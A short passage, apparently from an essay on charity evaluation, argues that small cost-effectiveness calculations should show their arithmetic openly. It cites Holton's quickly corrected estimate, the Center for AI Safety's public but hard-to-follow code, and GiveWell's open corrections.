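A short spreadsheet is enough for a calculation this small. Readers could correct Holton's estimate within hours because the arithmetic was in the comment. The Center for AI Safety's code was also public, but some readers found it hard to follow. If someone finds a mistake, the assessor should correct it as openly as GiveWell did and say how much the break-even changed.
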